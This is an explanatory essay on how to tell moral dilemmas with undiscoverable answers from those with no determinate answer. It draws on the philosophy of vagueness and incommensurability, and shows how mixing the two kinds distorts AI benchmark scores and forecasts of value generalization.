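# Telling moral dilemmas beyond human judgment apart from those with no determinate answer

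## The two kinds of dilemma and why they look alike

A moral dilemma, in the everyday sense, is a choice in which moral considerations support different options and none is clearly best. Some of these choices have a correct answer that people fail to find, while others may have no correct answer. The two kinds are hard to tell apart because thoughtful people disagree and stay unsure about both.

The difference matters to researchers who study how AI systems resolve conflicts between values. They usually score a model's choice against a reference label, the verdict of a majority or a panel of experts. The label is wrong if the dilemma has a correct answer that the majority or the experts missed. If there is no correct answer, no label could be right, and it makes little sense to count the model's choice as an error.

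A question has a *determinate answer* when some answer is correct, whether or not anyone can find it. A dilemma is *beyond human judgment* when it has a determinate answer that human evaluators cannot reach with the time, information and abilities they have. It is *morally indeterminate* when it has no determinate answer, so even someone who knew every relevant fact could not find one.

J. Robert G. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* (2017) illustrates the contrast with two versions of one story. You may have promised to vote for Mary as party president, and you then learn that Fred has much better policies. The example assumes that promises always bind. In the first version, you were at a party some time ago and are fairly sure, but not certain, that you promised. Either you did or you didn't, and that settles how you ought to vote, but you can't tell which way without more evidence, such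 as a recording of the party. In the second version, you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous, and you were drunk enough to make it unclear whether you could commit yourself to anything. A recording wouldn't help, because you already know all the underlying facts and they don't settle whether you promised.

Williams cautions that a vague word in a dilemma does not always make the answer indeterminate. A moral code might include a rule that a borderline promise automatically gives way to other considerations, in which case it is determinate that you ought to vote for Fred.

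### Ties, strict dilemmas and missing facts

Several other situations also leave evaluators stuck, and people often confuse them with moral indeterminacy.

In an exact tie, "both options are equally good" can be the correct answer. Kidney exchange programmes, which swap donors among patients whose own donors don't match, have to plan for ties. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020) describes a program that first finds the largest possible number of transplants, then uses priority weights to choose among the plans that reach it. Those plans tie if judged only by the number of transplants, and an evaluator using that measure would be right to say so. Most hard choices are probably not like this. In *Featured Philosopher* (2015), the philosopher Ruth Chang rejects the idea that one option is better without our knowing it, and also the idea that the two are equally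 good. In *Hard Choices* (2017), she proposes that the options are "on a par", meaning that they can be compared, but neither is better and they are not equal.

In a dilemma in the strict sense, every available option is wrong. *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) separates these from cases in which a person merely cannot know the right thing to do. Philosophers dispute whether any strict dilemmas exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, Kant, Mill and Ross all assumed that an adequate moral theory leaves no room for them, and philosophers began to challenge that assumption only in the last sixty years or so. Someone sorting cases can leave the dispute open, because a strict dilemma, if one exists, has a determinate answer, namely that every option is wrong. But a survey with two buttons, one per option, gives evaluators no way to report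 either this answer or a tie, so their votes scatter in a way that looks like disagreement about which option is better.

The last confusion comes from badly specified questions. Suppose evaluators are asked whether a father may look away from his two-year-old in a park for 50 seconds. Miriam Schoenfield points out in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness* (2016) that the answer in such a case depends on how many other adults are around, how mature the child is and what time of day it is. Evaluators who picture different circumstances will give different verdicts, and each may be right about the circumstances they pictured. Whoever wrote the question can fix this by adding a sentence with the missing details. The forgotten promise to Mary is beyond human judgment because the missing fact exists but nobody can supply it.

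### How a case can exceed human judgment

Even evaluators who have all the facts can fail to reach an answer. They may have too little time, no precedent to work from, or too many interacting parts to keep track of.

Lack of time can put a dilemma beyond the judgment of the person facing it. For example, an ambulance dispatcher might have one vehicle, two callers and twenty seconds to decide. One caller reports a fall and the other a faint. The calls contain enough detail, such as a blood-thinning drug mentioned in passing and a pulse counted aloud, for a specialist with an afternoon to study them to work out which patient needs the ambulance more, but the dispatcher has to guess.

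People can also misjudge a case because it has no precedent. Suppose a committee is the first ever asked to approve the release of mosquitoes with a gene that will spread until the local species dies out. Suppose also that the release would be right, because it would prevent thousands of deaths from malaria and do no lasting harm to anything else. The members might have every relevant study and still go wrong, since they have no earlier release to compare it with. One member reasons from pesticides and another from extinctions, and the two analogies point in opposite directions. Lack of precedent is the hardest of the three causes to confirm in practice, because one might also suspect that an unprecedented case has no determinate answer.

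Whether a dilemma is beyond human judgment also depends on who is judging and what tools they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on the philosopher Roy Sorensen, illustrates the general point with a boy whom people cannot classify as obese or not by looking at him. His mother calculates his body mass index, which may remove the doubt, since the doubt was relative to judging by eye. The calculation leaves some borderline cases of its own, and a better chart may resolve some of those. A question is an absolute borderline case only if no method would settle it, which is much harder to establish than that one method fails.

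### Three cases

*Case A*, a kidney exchange, has too many interacting parts. It involves 3,000 patients, each with a willing donor whose kidney is incompatible. Donors can swap in small cycles. In a cycle of three, the first donor gives to the second patient, the second donor to the third patient, and the third donor to the first. Cycles stay small because the surgeries have to happen at the same time. *Kidney Exchange* (Banik, Bhore and colleagues, 2025) explains that otherwise a donor could withdraw once their own partner had a kidney. Among 3,000 pairs there are about 4.5 million possible groups of two and 4.5 billion possible groups of three. Medical incompatibility rules out many of these, but someone still has to choose a set of cycles that don't overlap, so each choice rules out others.

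Everyone in Case A has agreed in advance on the rule for ranking plans. Britain has a real rule of this kind. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Living Donor Kidney Transplantation* (2026) lists five criteria in strict order. The first is the number of effective two-way exchanges, which includes three-way exchanges with a two-way exchange inside them. The second is the total number of transplants. The last is a score that rises with, among other things, waiting time and closeness of tissue match.

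Under such a rule, Case A provably has a determinate answer. The number of possible plans is finite and the rule ranks any two of them, so at least one plan has none ranked above it. If several tie for first place, the answer is that they are equally good. Banik and colleagues note that finding a top plan is NP-complete, which means that no known method is guaranteed to do it without the amount of computation rising extremely fast as the numbers grow. An unaided person could not do it, but software does well in practice. Britain's original program could handle only two-way swaps because of the computing required. The University of Glasgow's algorithms also search three-way exchanges and chains started by altruistic donors. In *Algorithms for Paired Kidney Donation*, the university estimates that the old program would have led to 715 transplants between August 2013 and December 2020, whereas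 its own algorithms led to 1,031.

An evaluator who has to say which of two plans is fairer to 3,000 patients under the rule in Case A faces a moral decision, and will probably get it wrong. One might object that Case A is only a computing problem, because the moral choices were made in writing the rule. This is partly right. In Britain, clinicians, statisticians and patient representatives make those choices together, as NHS Blood and Transplant's *Organ Offering Scheme Algorithms* describes. The order of the criteria is also a moral choice, since a plan with more transplants can rank below one with fewer. The answer to Case A is determinate given the rule, and whether the rule is the right one is a separate question.

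*Case B* adapts an example of Schoenfield's. A parent is watching a two-year-old in a city park. Looking away for one second is permissible and looking away for five minutes is not. As the seconds add up, looking away at some point is no longer permissible, though no particular second seems to make the difference. Case B fixes all the details: the park has a fence, no other adult is near, the child is calm, it is mid-afternoon, and the parent looks away for 40 seconds, which falls in the middle of the doubtful range. Even so, "permissible" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply, which makes this a *borderline case*. It is the standing example of moral indeterminacy, unless borderline cases have correct answers that nobody can know, as epistemicism holds.

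Nobody knows which kind of dilemma *Case C* is. A health agency can pay for either a programme that would restore sight to 1,000 people or one that would prevent 40 early deaths. Of 100 evaluators, 55 choose restoring sight and 45 choose preventing the deaths. The choice depends on whether preventing one early death is worth more or less than restoring sight to 25 people. There may be a correct exchange rate that evaluators miss because it depends on ages, remaining years of life, the burden on carers and many other factors that people combine badly in their heads. Or there may be no correct rate. Williams gives the example of a person deciding whether to take a bag of goods to a charity for the homeless or one for the arts. Following the philosopher John Broome, Williams holds that there is no fact about how much extra artistic activity among poor children is worth one more night of someone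 sleeping rough. Case C could be like that, or it could be an exact tie, though a tie would be quite a coincidence.

### Why the symptoms don't separate them

A study of moral judgment typically records which answer people chose, how confident they were and perhaps how long they took. None of these measurements distinguishes a dilemma whose answer people can't work out from one that has no determinate answer.

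The 55 to 45 vote in Case C could arise whether or not the dilemma has a correct answer. Suppose it has one, and each evaluator, working alone, has a 55% chance of finding it. Then we would expect 55 of the 100 to be right. If something about the case misleads people, so that each has only a 45% chance, we would expect the same split, but with the minority right. Now suppose there is no correct rate of exchange between preventing deaths and restoring sight. Each evaluator still has to press a button, so each uses their own rate, and the vote is 55 to 45 if 55 of them happen to value preventing a death at less than 25 restorations of sight. Pure guessing could also produce a split like this. If all 100 evaluators tossed fair coins, about 37% of such panels would split at least this unevenly.

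Low confidence doesn't distinguish the two cases either. An honest evaluator will mark "not confident" on a form in both, in Case A because there are too many plans to compare and in Case B because 40 seconds seems neither clearly fine nor clearly negligent. Williams leaves it open whether the uncertainty people feel about borderline cases is a different state of mind from ordinary uncertainty about facts. If philosophers who work on the question can't agree on that, a five-point confidence scale is unlikely to pick up the difference.

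Long deliberation doesn't reliably show that a moral question has an answer, because people deliberate for a long time when the stakes are high, and the stakes can be equally high whether or not there is an answer. People do stop thinking about some questions once they sense that there is no answer. Schoenfield's example is whether an apple called Kidd's Orange Red, a cross between a red variety and an orange one, is red. People don't lose sleep over this, because they suspect that only the use of a word is at stake. But borderline moral questions, Schoenfield observes, do keep us up at night. This is a philosopher's observation and not a measurement, but it seems right. Parents, for example, care whether they were negligent.

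### What mathematicians can prove and moralists cannot

In mathematics, too, a question whose answer nobody has found can look just like a question that has no answer. But mathematicians have sometimes proved which kind of question they had.

In 1900 David Hilbert included two famous open problems, the Riemann hypothesis and the continuum hypothesis, on his list of challenges for mathematicians. Bernhard Riemann had posed the first in 1859. It concerns where a certain function equals zero, which is tied to how prime numbers are spread along the number line. The problem stayed open for 167 years, although it had an answer all along that no one had been able to reach. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof produced with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) describes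 it as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran the code through several independent checkers and certified the proof a day later.

By contrast, the long search for a proof of the continuum hypothesis failed because the standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, cannot prove it. Georg Cantor had shown that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although both are infinite. The hypothesis is that no set of real numbers has a size in between. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Continuum Hypothesis*, Kurt Gödel showed in 1938 that the axioms cannot refute it, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it either.

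Mathematicians have a proof that the standard axioms don't settle the question, but they still disagree about whether it has a determinate answer. Cohen and others took the proof to show that the question has no answer, and that one can adopt either the hypothesis or its denial as an axiom without either choice being correct. Gödel thought that the standard axioms were too weak and that mathematicians needed better ones. New axioms have since settled many other questions that the old ones left open, but not this one.

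Ethics lacks even the first half of this, because it has no agreed list of axioms. Gödel and Cohen could prove something about what follows from the standard axioms of set theory because mathematicians had written them down and largely agreed to work from them. Rival moral theories differ on whether a case has a determinate answer, as well as on what the answer is. Schoenfield mentions a version of utilitarianism on which one must always produce the most pleasure and it is never vague which outcome has the most. If that theory is true, Case B has a determinate answer. But a proof that started from the theory would convince only people who already accepted it.

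Case A avoids the problem because its participants agreed on a rule, which serves the same purpose as axioms. The health agency in Case C could try adopting a rule too, such as counting one early death prevented as equal to restoring 30 people's sight. Preventing 40 deaths would then count as 1,200 restorations, which is more than 1,000, so under the rule the agency should prevent the deaths. But it would be as unclear as before whether 30 was the right number.

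## What it can mean for a moral question to have no determinate answer

Philosophers who agree that Case B is borderline disagree about what makes it so. Some think people have never defined "permissible" precisely enough to settle whether it applies to a parent who looks away for 40 seconds. Others think morality itself is indeterminate here. Epistemicists think there is a correct answer that we can't find out, and if they are right, Case B isn't morally indeterminate.

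Borderline cases occur throughout ethics. In *Vague Value*, Dougherty (2013) gives the example of rescuing a friend when doing so leaves strangers worse off. The rescue is permissible if it affects only a few strangers and wrong if it affects very many, but no exact number seems to be the limit. In Schoenfield's case Amputations, it is wrong to cut off someone's arm to save one life but permissible to do so to save a billion. Case B is a version of her case Diversions, in which the parent is a father called Darryl.

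Schoenfield uses a criterion from the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes to identify where the indeterminacy lies. Vagueness is in the world itself if it "would remain even if we spoke a perfect language and were omniscient". A perfect language contains exactly the predicates needed to describe fundamental reality completely and accurately. We can apply the criterion by imagining someone who speaks this language and knows everything about Darryl, his daughter and the park. If this person can say whether 40 seconds is permissible because they know something we don't, the problem was our ignorance. If the puzzle disappears once they put the question in better words, the problem was our language. If they still find no answer, the vagueness is in morality.

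Schoenfield argues that moral realists must attribute moral vagueness to morality itself. The realists she has in mind believe that moral truths are necessary and belong to the deep structure of the world, whatever anyone thinks or says about them. She argues by elimination, trying to show that these realists can't attribute the vagueness to language or ignorance.

### Indeterminacy in language

Nobody has set exactly how long a parent may look away. Suppose that 21 cut-offs, from 30 seconds to 50, all fit the way people use the word "permissible" in a park like this one. On each cut-off, looking away for up to that long is permissible and anything longer is not. Looking away for 10 seconds is permissible on every cut-off, so it is determinately permissible. Looking away for 40 seconds is permissible on the 11 cut-offs from 40 to 50 and impermissible on the 10 from 30 to 39. Nothing in our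 use of the word favours one cut-off over the rest, so whether looking away for 40 seconds is permissible has no determinate answer. Philosophers call this approach supervaluationism.

The main attraction of the semantic account is that it requires nothing strange in the world. A pile of sand has an exact number of grains, and only the word "heap" is imprecise. The account also explains why further investigation doesn't help. Abasnezhad (2019) points out in *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* that if John is borderline tall, learning that his height is 177.65746 cm won't settle whether he is tall.

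Schoenfield's objection starts from an imaginary community whose members use "permissible" slightly more generously than we do. They apply it to looking away for 50 seconds, which she supposes we would call "impermissible". With an ordinary vague word, such a claim would be true in the community's own sense of the word. People who called more men bald than we do, for example, would mean something slightly different by "bald". If "permissible" works the same way, its meaning shifts with small changes in usage.

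But then it should be possible to settle a moral question by studying usage. Schoenfield imagines a couple, Cheryl and her partner, agonising over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist brings them survey data on how their community uses the word "permissible". The couple, who are experts in the philosophy of language, work out that the community's usage fits only those meanings on which the abortion is permissible. If morality is independent of how people talk, this shouldn't settle their question. Anyone who takes reference labels from a majority vote should take this objection seriously, because a table of votes on what is permissible is a lot like the anthropologist's survey data.

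Abasnezhad replies that the folders could never do what the story requires. If the abortion is a real borderline case, the data will show that usage doesn't settle it. If most people say "permissible", the case wasn't borderline, and Cheryl was missing something about the word. It is also vague how large a majority would be enough. Wen (2024), in *Towards a Realist Shifty Semantic Account of Moral Vagueness*, builds on this reply to defend a view on which the meaning of "permissible" does shift, partly with usage and partly with factors outside speakers' control. The reply works against the story as told, but a woman who agonises over an abortion that most of her neighbours call permissible doesn't seem to have misunderstood a word.

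The alternative is that moral words keep their meaning when usage shifts a little. *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness* (Sud 2019) develops this idea to defend the linguistic account. On this view, the meaning of "wrong" depends on its role in practical reasoning. We go from "that was wrong" to blaming the person who did it, and the word refers to whichever property makes that step most rational. A community that blames people in the same way we do means the same thing by "wrong", even if its members apply the word to a few more or fewer acts, so the anthropologist's survey does not settle what the word means.

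Amputating a bystander's arm to save five people might have one precise property, wrong₁, but lack another, wrong₂. Sud finds it incredible that either property should be determinately the better basis for blame. So "wrong" doesn't determinately refer to either one, however people apply the word.

Schoenfield had anticipated a move of this kind. She argues that if nothing settles which property makes the reasoning correct, speakers of a perfect language would face the same problem, and by Barnes's criterion the vagueness is in the world. Sud answers that the criterion needs revising. Suppose we invent two words, "elecuark" and "quarton", and stipulate only that one of them refers to being an electron and the other to being a quark. Whether a given electron is an elecuark is then indeterminate, but nothing about the electron is vague. The criterion should therefore be whether vagueness remains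 in a language whose every word has a definite reference. No vagueness would remain in a language with separate words for wrong₁, wrong₂ and so on, even if no human could speak it.

Sud admits that, on this view, moral reality has to contain a great many precise properties that barely differ from one another. These must either be fundamental or arise from fundamental moral properties that nobody has discovered yet. This may not appeal to a realist who wanted a single fact about what is wrong.

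### Answers hidden from us

Epistemicists think that every vague word, including "permissible", has a sharp cut-off. Timothy Williamson, the view's best-known defender, argues that we can't know where it is. Suppose people are bald exactly when they have fewer than 3,832 hairs on their scalp. If people had used the word "bald" slightly differently, the number would have been 3,831, so anyone who named the right number would be right only by luck, which isn't knowledge. On this view, Case B has a longest permissible time, perhaps 37 seconds, but nobody could know that it was 37.

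Many people find this preposterous. Dougherty, in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, imagines a zygote growing into a child in an artificial incubator, and asks whether there is a specific millisecond at which it acquires a higher moral status than a cat. But ordinary logic already leads a good part of the way to the epistemicist's conclusion, as Hawthorne (2022), in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, shows with Darryl's case:

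1. Darryl may look away for 1 second, and he may not look away for 300 seconds.
2. If adding one more second never turned a permissible time into an impermissible one, we could count up from 1 and conclude that 300 seconds was permissible.
3. So there is some number of seconds that is permissible although one second more is not.
4. Nobody is in a position to know which number it is. (Anyone who thinks they can tell should try it with nanoseconds.)
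5. So there is a moral truth about Darryl that nobody is in a position to know.

Supervaluationists must accept this too, since each of the 21 cut-offs has a last permissible second. They will add that this second differs from one cut-off to the next, so no particular second is determinately the last. So the logic doesn't prove epistemicism, but it makes the view hard to reject merely because it involves boundaries that nobody can know. In *How to Resist Epistemicism*, MacFarlane (2019) points out that theories of meaning that depart from the classical picture are also committed to such boundaries, but he sketches one that isn't.

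Schoenfield objects that Williamson's explanation makes the anthropologist's folders relevant again, because it relies on meanings that shift with usage. According to Hawthorne, this misunderstands the view. For Williamson, usage helps fix what a word means, but there is no procedure for working out the meaning from the usage, so the folders would leave Cheryl as ignorant as before. A superhuman being might work it out, but it would need to know people's usage and surroundings in microscopic detail and exactly how meaning depends on them. Hawthorne thinks that if Cheryl were convinced a being knew all this, she would naturally treat its verdict as settling the question.

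Some philosophers object that moral truths are supposed to guide action, which they can't do if nobody can know them. Dougherty asks how many cents you must be prepared to spend on a taxi to keep a promise to be punctual, and finds it hard to imagine knowing an exact minimum. Constantinescu argues in *Moral Vagueness* (2014) that a moral reason must be something a person could recognise if their reasoning improved as far as possible. Hawthorne replies that people can respond to a truth without knowing it. Darryl can think it fairly likely that 40 seconds is too long, worry about it, and look up sooner. Constantinescu's requirement also may not count against Williamson, who allows that creatures with far greater powers than ours might know the answers.

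Roy Sorensen holds a more extreme version of epistemicism, on which the correct answer in a borderline case is true without anything in the world making it true. We know ordinary facts through causal contact with whatever makes them true. Since nothing makes the answer in a borderline case true, no reasoner could know it. Schoenfield doubts that this explanation carries over to ethics. Realists never supposed that we learn moral truths through causal contact, so its absence can't explain why some moral truths are unknowable.

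Case B may also have a hidden answer without any vagueness. Hawthorne considers the possibility that "permissible" picks out one special property and would still have picked it out if people had talked slightly differently. Darryl's cut-off would then be sharp, and our failure to find it would be ordinary ignorance, like not knowing a rod's length to the nearest nanometre. Case B would look borderline to us but would actually be an extreme example of a question beyond human judgment.

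### Indeterminacy in morality itself

If Schoenfield's argument by elimination succeeds, someone who knew everything and had a perfect vocabulary would still find no fact about whether Darryl may look away for 40 seconds. Apart from that argument, the view's greatest merit is that it makes sense of why parents agonise over Case B. They don't think they are worrying about what a word means, and on this view they are right.

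Schoenfield acknowledges that she offers no positive case for vagueness in the world. She refers readers to critics such as David Lewis, and suggests that anyone they convince can run her argument in reverse and give up either robust realism or moral vagueness. Her elimination of the alternatives is also incomplete. Sud has a consistent way of keeping the vagueness in language, though it has serious drawbacks, and Hawthorne's defence of Williamson seems to succeed against the argument about the anthropologist. So nobody has either established or ruled out vagueness in morality itself.

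Vagueness in morality itself would affect some old disputes in ethics. Many people think it is wrong to harm one person for the good of others unless enough lives are at stake. Critics object that any exact threshold would be arbitrary. If morality is vague, there may be no exact threshold to object to.

Case B has no determinate answer whether the indeterminacy comes from language or from morality itself, and greater intelligence wouldn't uncover one. The source therefore matters little for telling such cases apart from those beyond human judgment. If the source is the word "permissible", a city could announce that it now means "for up to 30 seconds" and get a clear answer, but only to a slightly different question.

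### An expressivist account

Expressivists, unlike realists, begin from a picture of the world without moral properties. They think that calling an act wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval. This makes the usual accounts of indeterminacy hard for them to use, because they can't simply assume that there is a moral part of reality that could be vague, or that there are several moral properties "wrong" could refer to. Baima (2014), in *The Problem of Ethical Vagueness for Expressivism*, concludes that expressivists can't account for moral vagueness, while Gamester (2025), in *Expressivism and Moral Vagueness*, tries to show that they can.

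According to Gamester, someone who calls a moral question indeterminate thinks, roughly, that the non-moral facts don't justify a verdict either way, given the correct moral principles. This sets Case B apart from the forgotten promise to Mary, where the facts do justify a verdict but the voter doesn't know them.

To say which questions are indeterminate, Gamester imagines people improving their moral outlook by their own standards, for instance by becoming better informed or more coherent. A verdict is stable if no further improvement would overturn it. A question has a determinate answer if every reasonable person could reach the same stable verdict in this way, and could reach no other. It is indeterminate if no verdict is stable, or if reasonable people could end up with opposite stable verdicts. Suppose two evaluators in Case C start from reasonable views, and after unlimited reflection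 one would settle on restoring sight and the other on preventing deaths. Case C would then be indeterminate, even though neither evaluator had any doubts left.

Gamester's account comes closest of these accounts to something a researcher could test, but its results depend heavily on who counts as reasonable. Two researchers with different standards of reasonableness could apply it correctly and still classify the same case differently. Gamester concedes that the account risks making indeterminacy too common, and suggests that a stricter standard would fix this.

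### When neither option is better

Moral indeterminacy may have sources other than vague words. Gamester mentions competing values that have no common measure. Case C, the choice between sight and life, looks like an example.

Two options are *incomparable* if neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang thinks some options that fit this description can still be compared. She calls those *on a par* and keeps "incomparable" for options that can't be. In her main argument, she compares Mozart with Michelangelo for creativity. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem exactly equal. A terrible sculptor is plainly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. A series of tiny improvements could make that sculptor as creative as Michelangelo. If no tiny improvement can turn an artist who is comparable with Mozart into one who isn't, Michelangelo must be comparable with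 Mozart too. One might well be suspicious of this argument, since the same kind of reasoning would show that a heap of sand remains a heap however many grains you take away.

John Broome thinks that hard comparisons are just vague ones. Suppose that in Case C every exchange rate between 15 and 40 restorations of sight for one early death prevented is acceptable. Preventing the 40 deaths is better at rates above 25, restoring sight to 1,000 people is better at rates below 25, and the two are equal at exactly 25. One of these three answers is therefore correct at every acceptable rate, but it is indeterminate which one. On Broome's view, "neither is better and they aren't equal" is false at every acceptable rate, whereas Chang would say it is true in a case of parity.

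Broome's argument concerns the edges of the supposed zone of incomparability. As the number of deaths prevented rises from 40 to 500, preventing the deaths goes from being incomparable with restoring sight to being clearly better, and presumably there is no sharp point where it becomes better. At a number in the blurry stretch, say 70, it is false that restoring sight is better, but it isn't false that preventing the deaths is better. Broome thinks this asymmetry is enough to make preventing the deaths better, in which case the stretch wasn't blurry after all. Since the edge of such a zone would surely be blurry, he concludes that there is no such zone. The weak point is the inference from the asymmetry, because having the stronger claim to be called "better" isn't obviously the same as being better.

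Chang replies that hard choices don't behave like borderline uses of a word. We can toss a coin over whether to call a borderline bald man bald and have nothing left to argue about, but if someone tosses a coin between two careers, the question of which was the better choice remains. The contrast works for baldness but not for Case B, where a coin toss wouldn't satisfy a worried parent either. So the feeling that something remains to be settled can't show that Case C involves parity rather than moral vagueness. Parity might even produce vagueness. Sud suggests that if two candidate meanings of "wrong" were on a par as a basis for blame, the word would be vague between them.

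The practical difference between the two views depends on which answers evaluators can give. If the form offers only "restoring sight is better", "preventing deaths is better" and "equally good", none of the three is determinately correct on either philosopher's view. If it also offers "neither better nor equal", a case of parity has a correct answer, but a case that is vague in Broome's sense still has none.

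### What this means for sorting cases

The accounts differ on whether Case B has a correct answer and on whether a reasoner more able than any human could find it.

| If this is true of Case B | Does it have a correct answer? | Could a more able reasoner find it? |
|---|---|---|
| The word "permissible" is vague | No | No |
| Morality itself is vague | No | No |
| Different reasonable people would reach opposite stable verdicts (Gamester) | No | No, though each might settle on a verdict |
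| Williamson's epistemicism | Yes | Perhaps, with superhuman powers |
| Ordinary ignorance of a sharp cut-off (Hawthorne) | Yes | Perhaps |
| Sorensen's epistemicism | Yes | No |

If Williamson is right, Case B is beyond human judgment, and much further beyond it than the kidney exchange in Case A. Language models are trained on an enormous amount of human usage, which gives them something like the anthropologist's folders. They would still lack the rule for getting from usage and surroundings to meaning, and nobody knows how to state that rule or train a model to follow it. A forecaster who accepts Williamson's view therefore has little reason to expect the next few generations of models to find Darryl's cut-off.

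If Sorensen is right, a further group of questions have determinate answers that no reasoner could ever know. Bernard Williams and Judith Jarvis Thomson denied that there could be unknowable moral facts. Gamester doubts that expressivists can make sense of moral facts that are inaccessible in principle, and adds that ordinary moral talk doesn't need them. Schoenfield considers the matter still controversial.

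A researcher studying AI systems may not have to settle whether a moral question has an unknowable answer or no determinate answer. One argument is that if no model can detect an unknowable answer, the answer can't influence any model's output, so the two kinds of question will look the same.

An unknowable truth can still be more or less likely, but how often a model answers "permissible" may not show whether it believes there is such a truth. A model that believes in a hidden cut-off, and thinks each of the 21 whole-second values from 30 to 50 seconds equally likely, should give looking away for 40 seconds an 11 in 21 chance of being permissible, or about 52%. For 45 seconds the chance is 6 in 21, or about 29%. If the model answers in proportion to its confidence, it will answer "permissible" at those rates. A model that believes there is no hidden cut-off and picks one of the 21 at random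 each time will produce the same rates. They depend on which cut-offs are acceptable, and that is the same whether or not one of them is correct.

Models might also behave differently because they have learned different views of vagueness. One that assumes a hidden answer exists might cautiously tell Darryl to look up after 30 seconds, while one that doesn't might tell him that 40 is as acceptable as 30. This difference would be worth forecasting, but it wouldn't be evidence about whether a hidden answer exists.

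So the argument holds, and a forecaster needs to know whether more ability would give access to an answer in a given case. Gamester's account shows why one model's progress can't establish this. As a model becomes more able, it may settle firmly on a verdict in Case C only because of the values it started with. An equally able model with different but reasonable values may settle on the opposite verdict.

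## How mixing the two kinds misleads forecasts of AI values

To forecast how AI systems will handle conflicts between values, researchers often score a series of models on the same dilemmas, plot the scores against model size or release date, and extend the line. They want to predict, among other things, *value generalization*, which is how a model's priorities among values carry over to conflicts that its training and instructions did not cover. The line will mislead them if some of the dilemmas have no determinate answer, because a more capable model can't answer those more accurately.

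### A formula for a mixed test

Suppose a test consists of two-option dilemmas, each with one reference label. A share q of them are morally indeterminate. The rest have determinate answers, their labels are correct, and the AI model finds the right answer to a share a of them. On the indeterminate dilemmas the labels are arbitrary, so the model matches them half the time. Its measured agreement with the labels, M, is then

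M = (1 − q)a + 0.5q

For example, suppose 40 of 100 dilemmas are indeterminate and a model answers 80% of the other 60 correctly. We would expect 48 matches from correct answers and 20 by luck, so M is 0.68.

According to *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), two policies that choose at random agree on about 49.4% of the scenarios in a real test called MoralChoice. The test has 1,367 two-option scenarios, ranging from a lifeguard who sees someone struggling in the water to a terminally ill mother who asks for help to die.

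But AI models learn from human writing, so they may pick up which way people lean even on questions where neither option is correct. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports how six models did on dilemmas from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, and describes them as having no objectively correct answer. If that were true of all of them, and models matched the recorded answers only by luck, accuracy would be about 50%. Without any hint, four of the six models reached between 65% and 71%. Either some of the dilemmas do have correct answers, which is plausible when the choice is between a person and a pet, or the models had learned to predict people's leanings, and probably both are true.

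We can allow for this by replacing 0.5 with m, the rate at which a model matches the labels on indeterminate dilemmas. If q is 0.4 and a stays at 0.8, raising m from 0.5 to 0.9 raises M from 0.68 to 0.84. Researchers would see a gain of 16 points even though the model was no better at finding correct answers. Even if m stays at 0.5, a mixed test produces several other mistakes.

### A false ceiling

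Suppose 40% of a test is indeterminate, and three successive models answer 60%, 70% and 80% of the rest correctly. Their scores are 56%, 62% and 68%. A forecaster who sees only these scores may expect three more gains of six points each.

| Model | Accuracy where there is an answer (a) | Expected score (M) | Straight-line forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.56 | |
| Second | 0.7 | 0.62 | |
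| Third | 0.8 | 0.68 | |
| Fourth | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Fifth | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Sixth | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The forecast works for two more models and then fails. The fifth model correctly answers every dilemma that has a determinate answer, but it still misses half of the arbitrary labels on the rest. In general, the highest score we can expect is 1 − q/2, where q is the share of dilemmas with arbitrary labels. On a test of 1,000 dilemmas, luck would typically move a perfect model's score by only about one percentage point, which is too little to make up the difference.

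When the scores level off at 0.80, AI models have made every gain the test could measure. But the forecaster may conclude that the models have reached the limit of their moral ability well short of perfection, and perhaps that they need a different kind of training.

The earlier scores are misleading too. Each ten-point improvement in accuracy raises the score by only six points, so progress looks slower than it is. The third model gets about 12% of the dilemmas wrong, but a reader would naturally infer 32% from its score of 0.68. The other 20% are mismatches with labels that were never correct.

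### A false decline

Studies of value generalization compare a model's behaviour on familiar dilemmas with its behaviour on new ones. If people have already worked out answers to many of the familiar dilemmas, a larger share of the new ones may well be indeterminate. Suppose that in both groups a model is right about 90% of the dilemmas that have answers and is marked right on half of those that don't. If 10% of the familiar dilemmas and 50% of the new ones are indeterminate, its score falls from 0.86 to 0.70. The model's values seem not to have generalized, even though it is just as accurate on the new dilemmas that have answers.

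Test designers can cause the same kind of drop by removing easy questions. Suppose a test has 1,000 dilemmas, 100 of them indeterminate, and a model is right about 90% of the others. The designers remove every dilemma on which the model matched the label, hoping to leave only the hard ones. This leaves 90 real errors and about 50 indeterminate dilemmas on which the model happened to miss the label. The indeterminate share has risen from 10% to 36%, and the highest score that a future model can expect has fallen from 0.95 to about 0.82. Every further round of removal makes this worse, because better models will fix the real errors but still miss the label on some of the indeterminate dilemmas.

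A change in the mixture can also hide a real decline. If a model's accuracy drops from 0.9 to 0.7 while the indeterminate share drops from 50% to 10%, its score falls only from 0.70 to 0.68, which most people would call stable.

### One score with many explanations

Someone might hope to correct for the mixture by working backwards from the score. Rearranging the formula gives a = (M − 0.5q)/(1 − q), but this needs a value for q, and the score doesn't supply one. A score of 0.68 is compatible with all of the following:

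| Indeterminate share (q) | Accuracy on the rest (a) | Highest score to expect from a better model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.725 | 0.90 |
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

These lead to very different forecasts. On the first line, the model is mediocre and its scores could rise by another 32 points, while on the last line it is already perfect and its scores will never rise further.

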